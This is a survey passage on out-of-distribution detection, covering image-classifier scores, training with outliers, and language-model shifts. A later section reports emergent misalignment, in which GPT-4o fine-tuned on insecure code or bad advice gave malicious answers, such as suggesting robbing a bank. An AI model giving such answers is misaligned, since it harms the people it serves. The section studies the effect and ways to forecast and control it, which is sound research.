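| Drawn from an ordinary source | Foggy photographs, ImageNet-V2 | House numbers shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier |
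| Selected because a model failed | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-O |
| Altered by a search | Adversarial examples | Noise altered to raise confidence |

The case for testing the two problems separately is much stronger than the case that their causes are unrelated. Geometry links a network's errors on noisy inputs to its errors under attack, and training that rewards every predictive feature leaves the network vulnerable to both shifts and attacks. But adversarial training improved performance on noisy images and harmed it on foggy ones, CEDA removed confidence on noise but not on altered noise, and resistance to attack did not predict accuracy on ImageNet-V2. A developer who has measured one kind of robustness therefore still has to measure the others.

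## Later detectors and the limits of what a classifier can reveal

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) uses only one number from a network's final output. Later detectors adjust the input, use the logits before softmax, measure distances between internal features, or retrain the network on examples of unfamiliar inputs. Most of them clearly beat MSP in the experiments that introduced them, but the advantage often shrinks or disappears with another network or dataset. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no such adjustment can work in general, because training a classifier only on familiar classes does not require it to learn what sets other inputs apart.

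### ODIN

ODIN, the detector that *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* introduced in 2017, makes two changes to MSP. It divides the logits by a temperature T, and it moves the image slightly in the direction that raises its top probability:

S(x; T) = maxᵢ exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

x̃ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

The detector runs the network again on the altered image x̃ and compares S(x̃; T) with a threshold. The alteration is the fast gradient sign method in reverse. It tends to raise the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between them.

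At a temperature of 1,000, every probability is close to 1/K, where K is the number of classes, but small differences remain:

S ≈ 1/K + (z_max − z_mean) / (K × T)

The score therefore ranks images by how far the top logit lies above the average logit. At a temperature of 1, it depends mostly on the gap between the top logit and the next-highest logits.

In the best-known result, a DenseNet (a convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10 had to reject cropped Tiny-ImageNet photographs. ODIN cut the false positive rate at 95% from 34.7% to 4.3%. Other combinations gained less:

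| Network and training set | Unfamiliar images | MSP | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet, cropped | 38.9% | 23.4% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet, resized | 82.2% | 44.3% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet, resized | 79.2% | 55.9% |

The researchers chose T and ε separately for each unfamiliar dataset, using 1,000 of its images, and tested on the rest. They report that the choice of tuning images mattered little, but a deployed system may have no unfamiliar images to tune on. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) criticize most work on improved detectors for tuning them on a type of anomaly that also appears in the test.

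### The overall level of the logits

The ODIN score, like MSP, depends only on differences between logits. Two other scores also keep their overall level. The maximum logit is simply z_max. The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed, combines all the logits:

E(x) = −log( exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ) )

Familiar inputs tend to have low energy, so it is convenient to use −E, which is higher for familiar inputs. The three scores are related by

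log(MSP) = z_max + E(x)

Familiar inputs tend to have a higher z_max and a lower E, so the two terms partly cancel in MSP. These made-up logits for the cat, dog and horse classifier show the effect:

| Image | Logits (cat, dog, horse) | MSP | Maximum logit | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low overall level | 2, 1, 0 | 67% | 2 | 2.41 |
| The same logits plus 10 | 12, 11, 10 | 67% | 12 | 12.41 |
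| Cat that could pass for a dog | 8, 7.5, 1 | 62% | 8 | 8.47 |
| Bicycle | 3, 0, 0 | 91% | 3 | 3.09 |

Adding 10 to every logit leaves MSP at 67% but raises the negative energy from 2.41 to 12.41. The bicycle has a higher MSP than the ambiguous cat because none of its other logits is close to the top one, but the cat is more familiar by both energy and maximum logit.

In a CIFAR-10 network tested by Liu and colleagues, a familiar image and a photographed house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, using energy instead of softmax confidence cut the average false positive rate over six unfamiliar datasets from 51.0% to 33.0%. Most of the benefit came at that threshold, since average AUROC, which covers all thresholds, rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On images of textures, AUROC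 fell from 88.5% to 85.2%.

Liu and colleagues argue that energy is aligned with the probability density of the input, because training lowers the energy of familiar examples. But cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits, so a network could add the same amount to every logit for an image without changing its loss. Training therefore does not directly fix the level that energy measures, and researchers have to test whether that level is informative for each kind of model.

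The choice between maximum softmax probability (MSP) and the maximum logit seems to matter most when there are many similar classes. A photograph of a terrier may get a low MSP because the network divides its probability among several breeds, not because the image is unfamiliar. For a network trained on 365 kinds of scene, Hendrycks and colleagues found that switching from MSP to the maximum logit raised average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%. It rose from 85.2% to 87.2% for an ImageNet network, and only from 90.1% to 90.2% for CIFAR-10, which has ten distinct classes.

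The level of the logits is less useful in CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports that familiar and unfamiliar images often have similar average logits in CLIP, but familiar images tend to have one dominant logit while unfamiliar ones tend to have a flatter set. MSP generally separates the two better than the maximum logit does in this case. The paper's score, LogitGap, is the average gap between the top logit and the others. In its basic form, it ranks images exactly as ODIN's softmax score does at a very high temperature.

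### Distance between features

A detector can also ignore the logits and use the features from which the network computes them. The detector that Lee and colleagues tried on both unfamiliar and attacked images measures how far these features lie from the nearest training class:

M(x) = −min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here h is the list of features for the image, μ_c is the average feature list for training images of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, shared by all classes, which describes how features vary within a class. The quantity after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far h is from μ_c relative to how much the training data vary in that direction.

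Suppose two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. An image that differs from the cat average by 2 in the first feature alone has a squared distance of (2/2)² = 1. An image that differs by only 0.5 in the second feature has a squared distance of (0.5/0.1)² = 25, so it counts as much less familiar, even though it is closer to the average in ordinary straight-line distance.

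Lee and colleagues justify the formula by relating it to softmax. If each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution and all classes have the same covariance, the probability of each class given the features has exactly the softmax form. They infer that the features of a trained softmax classifier might be distributed this way, though other distributions could give the same probabilities.

For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, MSP had a false positive rate of 67.5% at a 95% true positive rate. Using distance in the final features reduced this to 45.5%, still far worse than ODIN's 13.5%. Reaching 3.6% required both an input step like ODIN's and distances combined from several layers.

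### Training with outliers

Outlier exposure changes the network instead of the score. During training, the network also receives unlabelled images from outside its classes and learns to be uncertain about them. The training loss is

average cross-entropy on training images + α × average cross-entropy between uniform probabilities and the network's output on outliers

where α sets the weight of the outliers. If an outlier gets logits of 2, 1 and 0, it adds 1.41 to the outlier average, while equal probabilities would add only 1.10. CEDA, the training method of Hein and colleagues, works similarly but uses noise as the outliers.

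Liu and colleagues also developed a version based on energy. It adds two penalties to the ordinary loss:

(max(0, E(x_in) − m_in))² + (max(0, m_out − E(x_out)))²

These apply when a familiar image has energy above the limit m_in or an outlier has energy below the limit m_out. On a CIFAR-10 network, outlier exposure cut the average false positive rate at 95% from 51.0% to 8.5%, and the energy version cut it to 3.3%. Both used a large collection of small web images as outliers. Both methods helped much more than changing the score alone.

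When Li and colleagues trained a smaller CIFAR-10 network with outlier exposure, it became better at detecting most sets of new classes, though not MNIST digits, which look very different from the outlier photographs. But it became less accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and its accuracy on shifted images of familiar classes fell by more than 10%. Training a network to give low confidence on a wide variety of images may also lower its confidence on an unusual photograph of a dog. Li and colleagues therefore want developers to decide whether a system needs to detect a shift or keep working under it.

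### Which detector wins

By the early 2020s there were dozens of detectors, and researchers had often tested them on different data. The OpenOOD benchmarks, including the 2023 version by Zhang and colleagues, compared them on common tests. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) recounts that no detector was best on every benchmark.

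How a classifier is trained also affects how well detectors work on it, and a more accurate classifier is not always easier to monitor. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe a study by Krumpl and colleagues that tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet models, all ResNet-50s trained in different ways. No detector was best for every training recipe. Average AUROC rose with accuracy from adversarially trained models to the standard recipe, then fell slightly for recipes that gained accuracy through strong regularisation, such as blending training images together.

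Their own benchmark compares 22 scores on networks trained on four sets of small images. They used CLIP to measure how close each unfamiliar dataset was to the training data, and grouped the datasets as near, middle or far. For a convolutional network trained from scratch, energy and the maximum logit did best on near datasets, while scores based on feature geometry became more competitive as the distance grew. For a fine-tuned vision transformer, most of the leading scores on more distant datasets measured how badly a few main directions reconstruct an image's features.

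Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute much of this variation to how tightly each class's features cluster and how closely they align with the last layer's weights. They trained a predictor to shortlist detectors using only such measurements. When they moved it from one convolutional design to another, the best detector on its shortlist came much closer to the best available than any single fixed choice did. But on 47 ImageNet models, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well. So engineers still can't reliably choose a detector without testing it on relevant unfamiliar data.

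MSP does better at detecting errors on familiar data. In the same benchmark, scores computed from softmax probabilities dominated that task for both kinds of network. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) cites work by Xia and Bouganis, which found that many methods that beat MSP at detecting unfamiliar inputs become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The ambiguous cat in the earlier table shows why. The image is familiar, so an OOD detector should accept it, and energy is better than MSP for that task. But the classifier is only 62% confident that it is a cat and may well be wrong, so an error detector should flag it. The most useful evidence for flagging it is how close the top two logits are, and energy largely discards that information.

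The two signals can still complement each other. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* discards the 512 directions in which the training features vary most, then uses the remaining directions to measure how far an image's features lie from the training examples of the predicted class. It combines this distance with MSP, using a weight chosen on familiar data. The combination matched or beat MSP at detecting errors in 382 of 385 pairings of a network with a shifted test set. The gains were largest on natural shifts and for networks whose MSP detected errors poorly. Where MSP already worked well, the gains were often only a fraction of a percentage point.

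### Training data from a single domain

Most benchmarks test models trained on varied collections such as CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Many real systems learn from a single kind of image, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs, and training on such narrow data can make even bizarre inputs hard to detect.

*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason. Suppose an image contains class features, which distinguish one disease from another, and domain features, which show that it is an X-ray. If every training image is an X-ray, the domain features don't help predict the label. The paper proves that a representation that keeps all the information about the label, and as little else as possible, contains no domain information. A detector that uses this representation cannot tell an X-ray from a holiday photograph that produces similar class features.

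Real networks do not compress their inputs this completely, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, but experiments show the same tendency. *Beyond the Class Subspace* tested detectors on eight single-domain datasets, including tissue slides, satellite images, food and rocks. For each one, the researchers held some classes back as new classes from the same domain and took other images from different domains. These are average AUROC figures for a ResNet-50, except where the table names another model:

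| Detector | Images from other domains | New classes from the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 81.0% | 73.0% |
| Energy | 81.7% | 72.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 91.2% | 72.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance, frozen DINOv2 features | 99.6% | 62.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance, after teacher-guided training | 95.6% | 77.6% |

DINOv2 is a vision model pretrained on a broad range of images. Its features identified images from other domains almost perfectly without training on the task, but did worst on new classes. A model that has never learned to tell tissue types apart can recognise that an image shows tissue, but not that the tissue is a new type.

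Teacher-guided training is meant to combine the two abilities. While the ResNet learns its classes, it is also trained to predict the part of the DINOv2 features that does not distinguish those classes. This improved the results in both columns, but at 77.6%, many new classes still go undetected. Yang and colleagues instead keep the models separate. Their system first rejects images whose frozen DINOv2 features are unusually far from those of the training data, then applies an ordinary detector to the rest.

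### Uncertainty about the label

Li and colleagues think these failures have a common source. A detector based on logits measures whether the network is uncertain which familiar label to choose, and one based on features measures whether the input's features are far from those of the training data. Neither directly measures whether the input came from a different distribution.

Even images from the training distribution can have uncertain labels. A photograph of a desk with a laptop on it has two correct ImageNet labels, so a good classifier should divide its probability between them. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find ImageNet images with several valid labels, and tested how well the logit-based scores distinguished them from photographs of objects outside the ImageNet classes. The AUROC was only around 60%.

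A classifier can also label unfamiliar images with high confidence. A small network trained to separate cars from trucks confidently classified many dogs as trucks, and its confidence on dogs overlapped almost entirely with its confidence on real trucks. Larger networks made similar errors. ImageNet classifiers were as confident about images of striped textures as about their own classes, so all the logit-based scores performed close to chance on them. Across 14 models and three unfamiliar datasets, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) had an average false positive rate of 66.5% at a 95% true positive rate.

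Bayesian methods and ensembles try to detect unfamiliar inputs better by measuring uncertainty about the network's parameters. That uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate. With unlimited familiar data it would vanish, even though the network could still encounter unfamiliar inputs such as bicycles and house numbers. Li and colleagues tested this with a Bayesian last layer that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, it got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and its performance approached that of an ordinary network.

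One of their examples is less convincing. They fine-tuned BART, a language model, on the same kind of sentence pairs that McCoy and colleagues used with BERT, then tested it on pairs from image captions. The detectors classified at least 95% of the new pairs as familiar. But the three labels still apply to these pairs, so BART may have labeled many of them correctly, just as a film review classifier can be right about product reviews.

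### Distance in features

The clearest case against distance scores comes from a network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. The network was 95% accurate on images of those classes, but when Li and colleagues used Mahalanobis distance to separate them from images of dogs, the AUROC was only 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats. Training did not reward it for learning how cats differ from dogs, because a network can tell a cat from an airplane or a truck by its fur, legs or face, which dogs also have.

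To see how much information the features contain, the researchers trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar features, which a real detector would not have. They tested it on new examples from the same two sources, using four ImageNet models and three unfamiliar datasets. The oracle still could not separate the harder datasets cleanly from ImageNet. They call the remaining error irreducible.

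"Irreducible" is too strong, because the oracle was limited to a flat boundary through the final features. A nonlinear detector might do better, and so might one that uses earlier layers, which Lee and colleagues found were often more informative. But the experiment shows that a flat boundary through the final features misses much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images.

Ordinary detectors also failed to use all the available information. Li and colleagues gave the Mahalanobis detector some of the oracle's advantage by using the unfamiliar images to choose how many of the main directions of variation it included. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions depended on the unfamiliar dataset, so researchers cannot identify them without examples of what the detector must detect. Directions chosen for new object classes made the detector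 worse at detecting textures and wildlife photographs.

Combining logits and features does not solve this, because both can fail on the same image. In the tests by Li and colleagues, combined scores helped with textures but had no consistent advantage elsewhere.

### Modelling the inputs themselves

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had suggested generative models as a remedy for fooling images. These models estimate p(x), the probability density of the input, but some of them gave high density to unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues argue that a better model would not necessarily fix this.

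By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is unfamiliar depends on the ratio

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

and a model of familiar data supplies only the denominator. In one of their examples, familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar inputs come from an identical curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs gives the highest density to numbers near 0, and its density separates the two groups with an AUROC of 85.5%. A terrible model, with its centre far to the left, gives higher density to smaller numbers. It reaches 92.1%, which is the best any score can do here.

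The terrible model does better only because the unfamiliar inputs happen to lie to the right. If they were centred on −2, its AUROC would be 7.9%, while the perfect model would still score 85.5%.

Density also depends on details that may be irrelevant. Suppose a training set contains equal numbers of dog and cat photographs, but the dogs span 1,000 breeds and the cats only 10. A model that captures how common each breed is could give any particular dog a low density because each dog breed is rare in the data. An engineer who wants to detect other animals would prefer a model that records only "cat" or "dog", but choosing the right level of detail requires first deciding what counts as unfamiliar.

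Experiments on real images support this. Li and colleagues fitted bell-shaped distributions to a ResNet's features for ImageNet, as the Mahalanobis detector does. As they deliberately made the fit worse, detection of new classes steadily improved. They also tested a diffusion model (the kind of system behind many image generators) trained on ImageNet. Its training loss worked reasonably well for detecting wildlife photographs but failed badly on textures, which the model could often reconstruct accurately without having trained on them.

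### What familiar data alone can teach

In the bell-curve example, the familiar data are the same whether the unfamiliar inputs lie to the right or to the left, but the best rule differs. An algorithm that learns only from the familiar data must produce the same rule in both cases, so it cannot be optimal in both.

Fang, Li and colleagues studied the general form of this problem in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). They considered algorithms that train only on labelled familiar data, and asked when enough examples would let one come as close as desired to the best available classifier and detector, whatever distribution the unfamiliar inputs come from. They proved that no algorithm can do this in several settings, including ones where familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. They also found conditions that make it possible, which combine a clean separation between the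 two kinds of input with a rich enough set of functions for the algorithm to choose from.

This standard is demanding because the algorithm must approach the best result for every unfamiliar distribution in the setting. The perfect density model in the example falls short of it in both directions, yet an AUROC of 85.5% might still be useful. The impossibility results rule out a universal guarantee, but they do not show that a given detector will fail on the inputs its system receives.

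### Practical gains, pretraining and known shifts

Detectors have continued to improve on standard tests. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) combines the maximum logit with a few of the next-highest ones, choosing how many to use for each model. On ImageNet, this reduced the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate by 6.73% compared with the maximum logit alone. This gain is useful if the unfamiliar inputs resemble those in the benchmark, but it does not answer the objection of Li and colleagues.

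Large pretrained models are a stronger reply. A network that has learned to distinguish thousands of things is more likely to have features that separate a dog from a cat, even if its current task does not need them. The tests by Li and colleagues show a substantial improvement. On photographs of objects from outside the ImageNet classes, these were the false positive rates at 95%:

| Model | MSP | Maximum logit |
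|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83% | 85% |
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 80% |
| Largest DINOv2 model | 56% | 45% |

Li and colleagues accept that broad pretraining generally helps, but point out that even the largest model missed many unfamiliar images and that its oracle still had an error of more than 5%. Some of the improvement may also come from familiarity, since the unfamiliar photographs in this test come from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes ImageNet, and models pretrained on that collection did much better than others with similar accuracy. Such a model is recognising things it has already seen, which is useful in practice but doesn't show that it can detect something new.

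Engineers who have examples of a particular kind of shift can also use them to train an extra class for unfamiliar inputs, which encourages the network to learn the relevant differences. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A hospital that expects photographs from the wrong department could therefore collect some and train a detector to reject them, but it would have to test separately whether the detector also flagged a disease missing from the training data.

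## Unfamiliar inputs and language models

A language model is also a softmax classifier. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training lowers the cross-entropy on real text. Unlike the cat, dog and horse classifier, it can write "I don't know". Almost every input has some acceptable response, so semantic shift in the strict sense rarely occurs. Deciding which inputs count as unfamiliar is much harder, because a language model learns from several distributions in turn.

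### Which training distribution?

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token on a large share of the world's public text. In post-training, they teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, using example answers and ratings of its own answers. A customer may later fine-tune the model, training it further on perhaps a few thousand examples of one task.

An input can be familiar from one stage of training and unlike anything in another. The remark "I feel bored" is ordinary in public text and in chats, but unlike the examples in a fine-tuning set of programming requests. A medical question in Hausa may be rare in pretraining data and rarer still in post-training data. Calling an input out-of-distribution for a language model therefore means little without naming the distribution. For most commercial models it is also partly a guess, because the makers of leading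 models do not publish their training data and outsiders usually can't check.

The distinction between accident and attack still applies to safety training, which can fail on an unusual format or on a prompt crafted to break it. Liu and colleagues note that language models still produce inappropriate content under distribution shift, despite substantial work on alignment.

The inputs a model will face are also hard to specify. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, point out that people choose what to ask a model after seeing what it can do. Accuracy in use is then

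Σₓ h(x|f) · t(x, f(x))

where t is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and h(x|f) is how often people give question x to model f. An ordinary test replaces h with a fixed distribution that does not depend on the model.

A more capable model can perform worse in practice if people misjudge what else it can do. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees B solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all three subjects. If the questions are evenly divided, B gets two-thirds of them right, while A gets everything right because the user gives it only arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements about how one answer changed people's expectations of another. When mistakes had serious consequences, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the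 questions people would choose for them, because people had become overconfident in the larger models' abilities.

Models have improved greatly since then. By late 2026, the best ones often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades. No training text contained those proofs, so language models can succeed on new problems, but this does not guarantee a low error rate on other new problems.

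### An experiment with known training data

Researchers can build the training distribution themselves instead of guessing what it contains. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, by training models from scratch on puzzles made of letters.

The puzzles use two operations. "Rotate" moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, and "shift" moves the first letter of the string to the end. To rotate and then shift ABCD, the model should write NOPQ as its intermediate step and OPQN as its answer. The models had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. The researchers also fine-tuned two existing models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, on the same kind of puzzle. These are the shares of puzzles with every step and the answer correct:

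| Test puzzles | Trained from scratch | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same combinations as in training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New combination of known operations | 0.01% | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| One known and one new operation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New operation only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The failures in the last two rows are less serious than they look. The model receives each operation as an arbitrary symbol, so training only on "rotate" provides no information about what the symbol for "shift" means, and a person would fail too.

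The second row is more informative because training had covered both operations. In one version, the model learned every pair except shift followed by shift. On that pair, it always got the intermediate step right but got the final answer right only 0.01% of the time. In its training data, a rotation had always followed an initial shift, so "after a shift, rotate" fitted the examples as well as "do what the second symbol says". This is another example of underspecification. The few correct answers were coincidental, because the two rules give the same result for 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, such as ANAN.

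The written reasoning could also be wrong even when the answer was right. A model trained only to rotate and then shift got every answer right when asked to shift and then rotate, because the order makes no difference to the result. But all its intermediate steps were wrong, since it still rotated first.

Changes of length caused similar failures. Models trained on four-letter strings solved no puzzles with two, three, five or six letters. After fine-tuning on two-step puzzles, Llama solved no one-step or three-step puzzles, and Qwen solved 0.26% of the three-step ones. To test format, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the puzzles. At a noise level of 5%, Llama's score fell from 100% to 32% and Qwen's to 10%. Some of the drop may be unavoidable if the noise removes a letter that the answer needs.

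Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a theorem:

test loss ≤ training loss + 2B × TV + sampling error

Here B is the largest possible loss, and TV, the total variation distance, measures the difference between the two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem puts an upper limit on the damage from a small shift, but it does not show that a large shift must cause failure. Once TV reaches one half, the limit exceeds B and gives no information about the loss.

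Small models trained on a single puzzle may not represent large models trained on a vast range of text. Zhao and colleagues found similar failures at every size they tried, and the two fine-tuned models are some evidence that the result applies more widely. But those two models learned the puzzle from narrow fine-tuning, in a notation that they could not interpret beforehand. The experiment does not test a large model that receives the same instructions in plain English and can draw on all the text about alphabets and ciphers in its training data. The researchers acknowledge that their puzzles lack the richness of natural language, and that they cannot measure how much a question differs from a commercial model's private training data.

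The failures were also easy to repair. Models quickly learned an unseen combination when examples of it made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. Broad training may therefore fill many of these gaps, although users can't easily tell which remain.

### Emergent misalignment

The puzzle experiment changed the inputs to a fixed model. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, and can alter its answers to ordinary questions that the training didn't cover.

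In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Models trained on secure code did not show this effect. Schreiber and Goldstein note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the rate of such answers was 20% on eight questions that the original researchers had selected for interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

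Another control dataset also contained insecure code, but the user had asked for the flaws for a legitimate purpose, such as testing a security scanner. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) classifies these examples as aligned. They let researchers separate the effect of the code from the effect of the intent it implies.

The effect extends beyond code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced it at OpenAI and also tested training on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Each dataset had 6,000 requests. Every set of incorrect answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. For example, after training on bad car advice, the model's first suggestion for making money quickly was to rob a bank.

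This is mainly "unpredictable" in the first sense used for image classifiers, because performance on the fine-tuning task does not reveal how the model behaves elsewhere. Testing the model on held-out programming requests could show that it had learned to write insecure code, but not how it would respond to someone who was bored.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found the second sense, disagreement between equally trained copies. They fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and insecure code, using two random seeds, and scored their completions of 240 neutral sentence openings from 0 to 10 for alignment. This table gives the difference between the secure and insecure versions for the five models that showed an effect on at least one seed:

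| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only the first two models showed the effect with both seeds. It usually appeared late in training, so stopping early avoided it while keeping an average of 93% of the coding skill the researchers meant to teach.

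Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers with different AI judges and cut-offs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on odd but harmless data, such as unpopular tastes in art, and judged 5.9% of its coherent answers misaligned. A rate of a few per cent is therefore weak evidence that harmful content in the training data caused the misalignment, unless a control model scores much lower.

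Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used such controls in a comparison of eight models and 13 datasets. The controls, trained on the same prompts with good answers, showed almost no effect. For each of eight kinds of bad behaviour, the researchers measured

(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. The average ran from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Schreiber and Goldstein had found that larger models were more susceptible, but here size had no clear relationship with the effect. The two studies used different data and measures, and the second included no model above 70 billion parameters. It also used one seed per combination, so some of the differences between models could be due to chance.

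### Explaining and forecasting the effect

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, and compared the features before and after fine-tuning. One feature, whose activity increased sharply after fine-tuning, was most active on the words of morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

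They propose that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters that would give it, because this lowers the training loss. This also strengthens those characters' other habits. As in the shape-and-colour example, a narrow rule ("give bad advice about cars") and a broad one ("act like a bad character") both fit the data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite earlier evidence that models learn the broad rule more easily. Still, Domingues and colleagues describe the explanation as contested, since rival accounts emphasise the intent implied by the data or the training process.

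The persona feature can give an early warning of misalignment. It became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the models' misalignment scores were still zero. The models began to fail the misalignment tests when bad examples reached 25% of the health data or 75% of the code.

Some of the effect is predictable before any fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activity on each test question before fine-tuning accounted for 20 to 50% of the later variation in alignment scores between questions. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which of 16 kinds of misbehaviour would increase when a given model was fine-tuned on a given dataset. Leading language models did poorly when simply asked, with AUROCs of 48 to 65%. A purpose-built system reached 80% on models and datasets it had not trained on. It uses an AI agent to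 read the data and rate how strongly and broadly the data encourages misbehaviour, then combines those ratings with past results in a simple statistical model.

So the fine-tuning data contain useful evidence that is missing from the score on the fine-tuning task. But the forecasts are about multiple-choice questions. When Chen and colleagues used them to remove risky training examples, it was unclear whether this helped in open-ended conversations.

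### Token probabilities and stated confidence

None of these studies tested the third sense of "unpredictable", whether a model's confidence helps predict its errors. A language model's confidence can mean the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer, which is the closest equivalent of maximum softmax probability (MSP). It can also mean the number the model writes when asked how sure it is.

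On multiple-choice questions, the first kind works almost exactly as in the 2017 baseline, with the answer letters as the classes. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) tested MSP on 14 chat models and five sets of questions. As with the early image classifiers, the probabilities didn't match how often the answers were correct, but they still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.

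Longer answers are harder to score by probability. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 95%, the whole answer has a probability of about 36%, and much of the remaining probability may belong to other wordings of the same answer. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) reports that token likelihood mainly reflects how familiar the language is, not whether the model can solve the problem. A wrong answer can therefore have a high likelihood if it is worded in familiar language.

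Stated confidence avoids the problem of wording, but recent tests have found it unreliable. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) examined models that answered 16 to 29% of a set of ten-choice questions correctly. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above their token-probability confidence. These were weak models, so the results may not hold for the best ones. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), the stated confidence of instruction-tuned models on scientific questions did not correlate with accuracy, so it could not even be used to rank answers by how likely they were to be correct.

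A comparison across languages comes closer to testing unfamiliar inputs. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) gave seven models multiple-choice questions in English and in African languages, which are probably much rarer in the models' training data. Token probability and stated confidence were about equally well calibrated in English. In the African languages, the expected calibration error was 0.43 for token probability and 0.56 for stated confidence, so large that neither measure could serve as a probability of being right. Stated confidence was also worse than token probability at ranking answers, both in English and in the African languages.

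This doesn't settle which signal is better in general. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that earlier studies reached opposite conclusions, and shows that which signal does better can depend on the method of comparison, even when the answer is the same.

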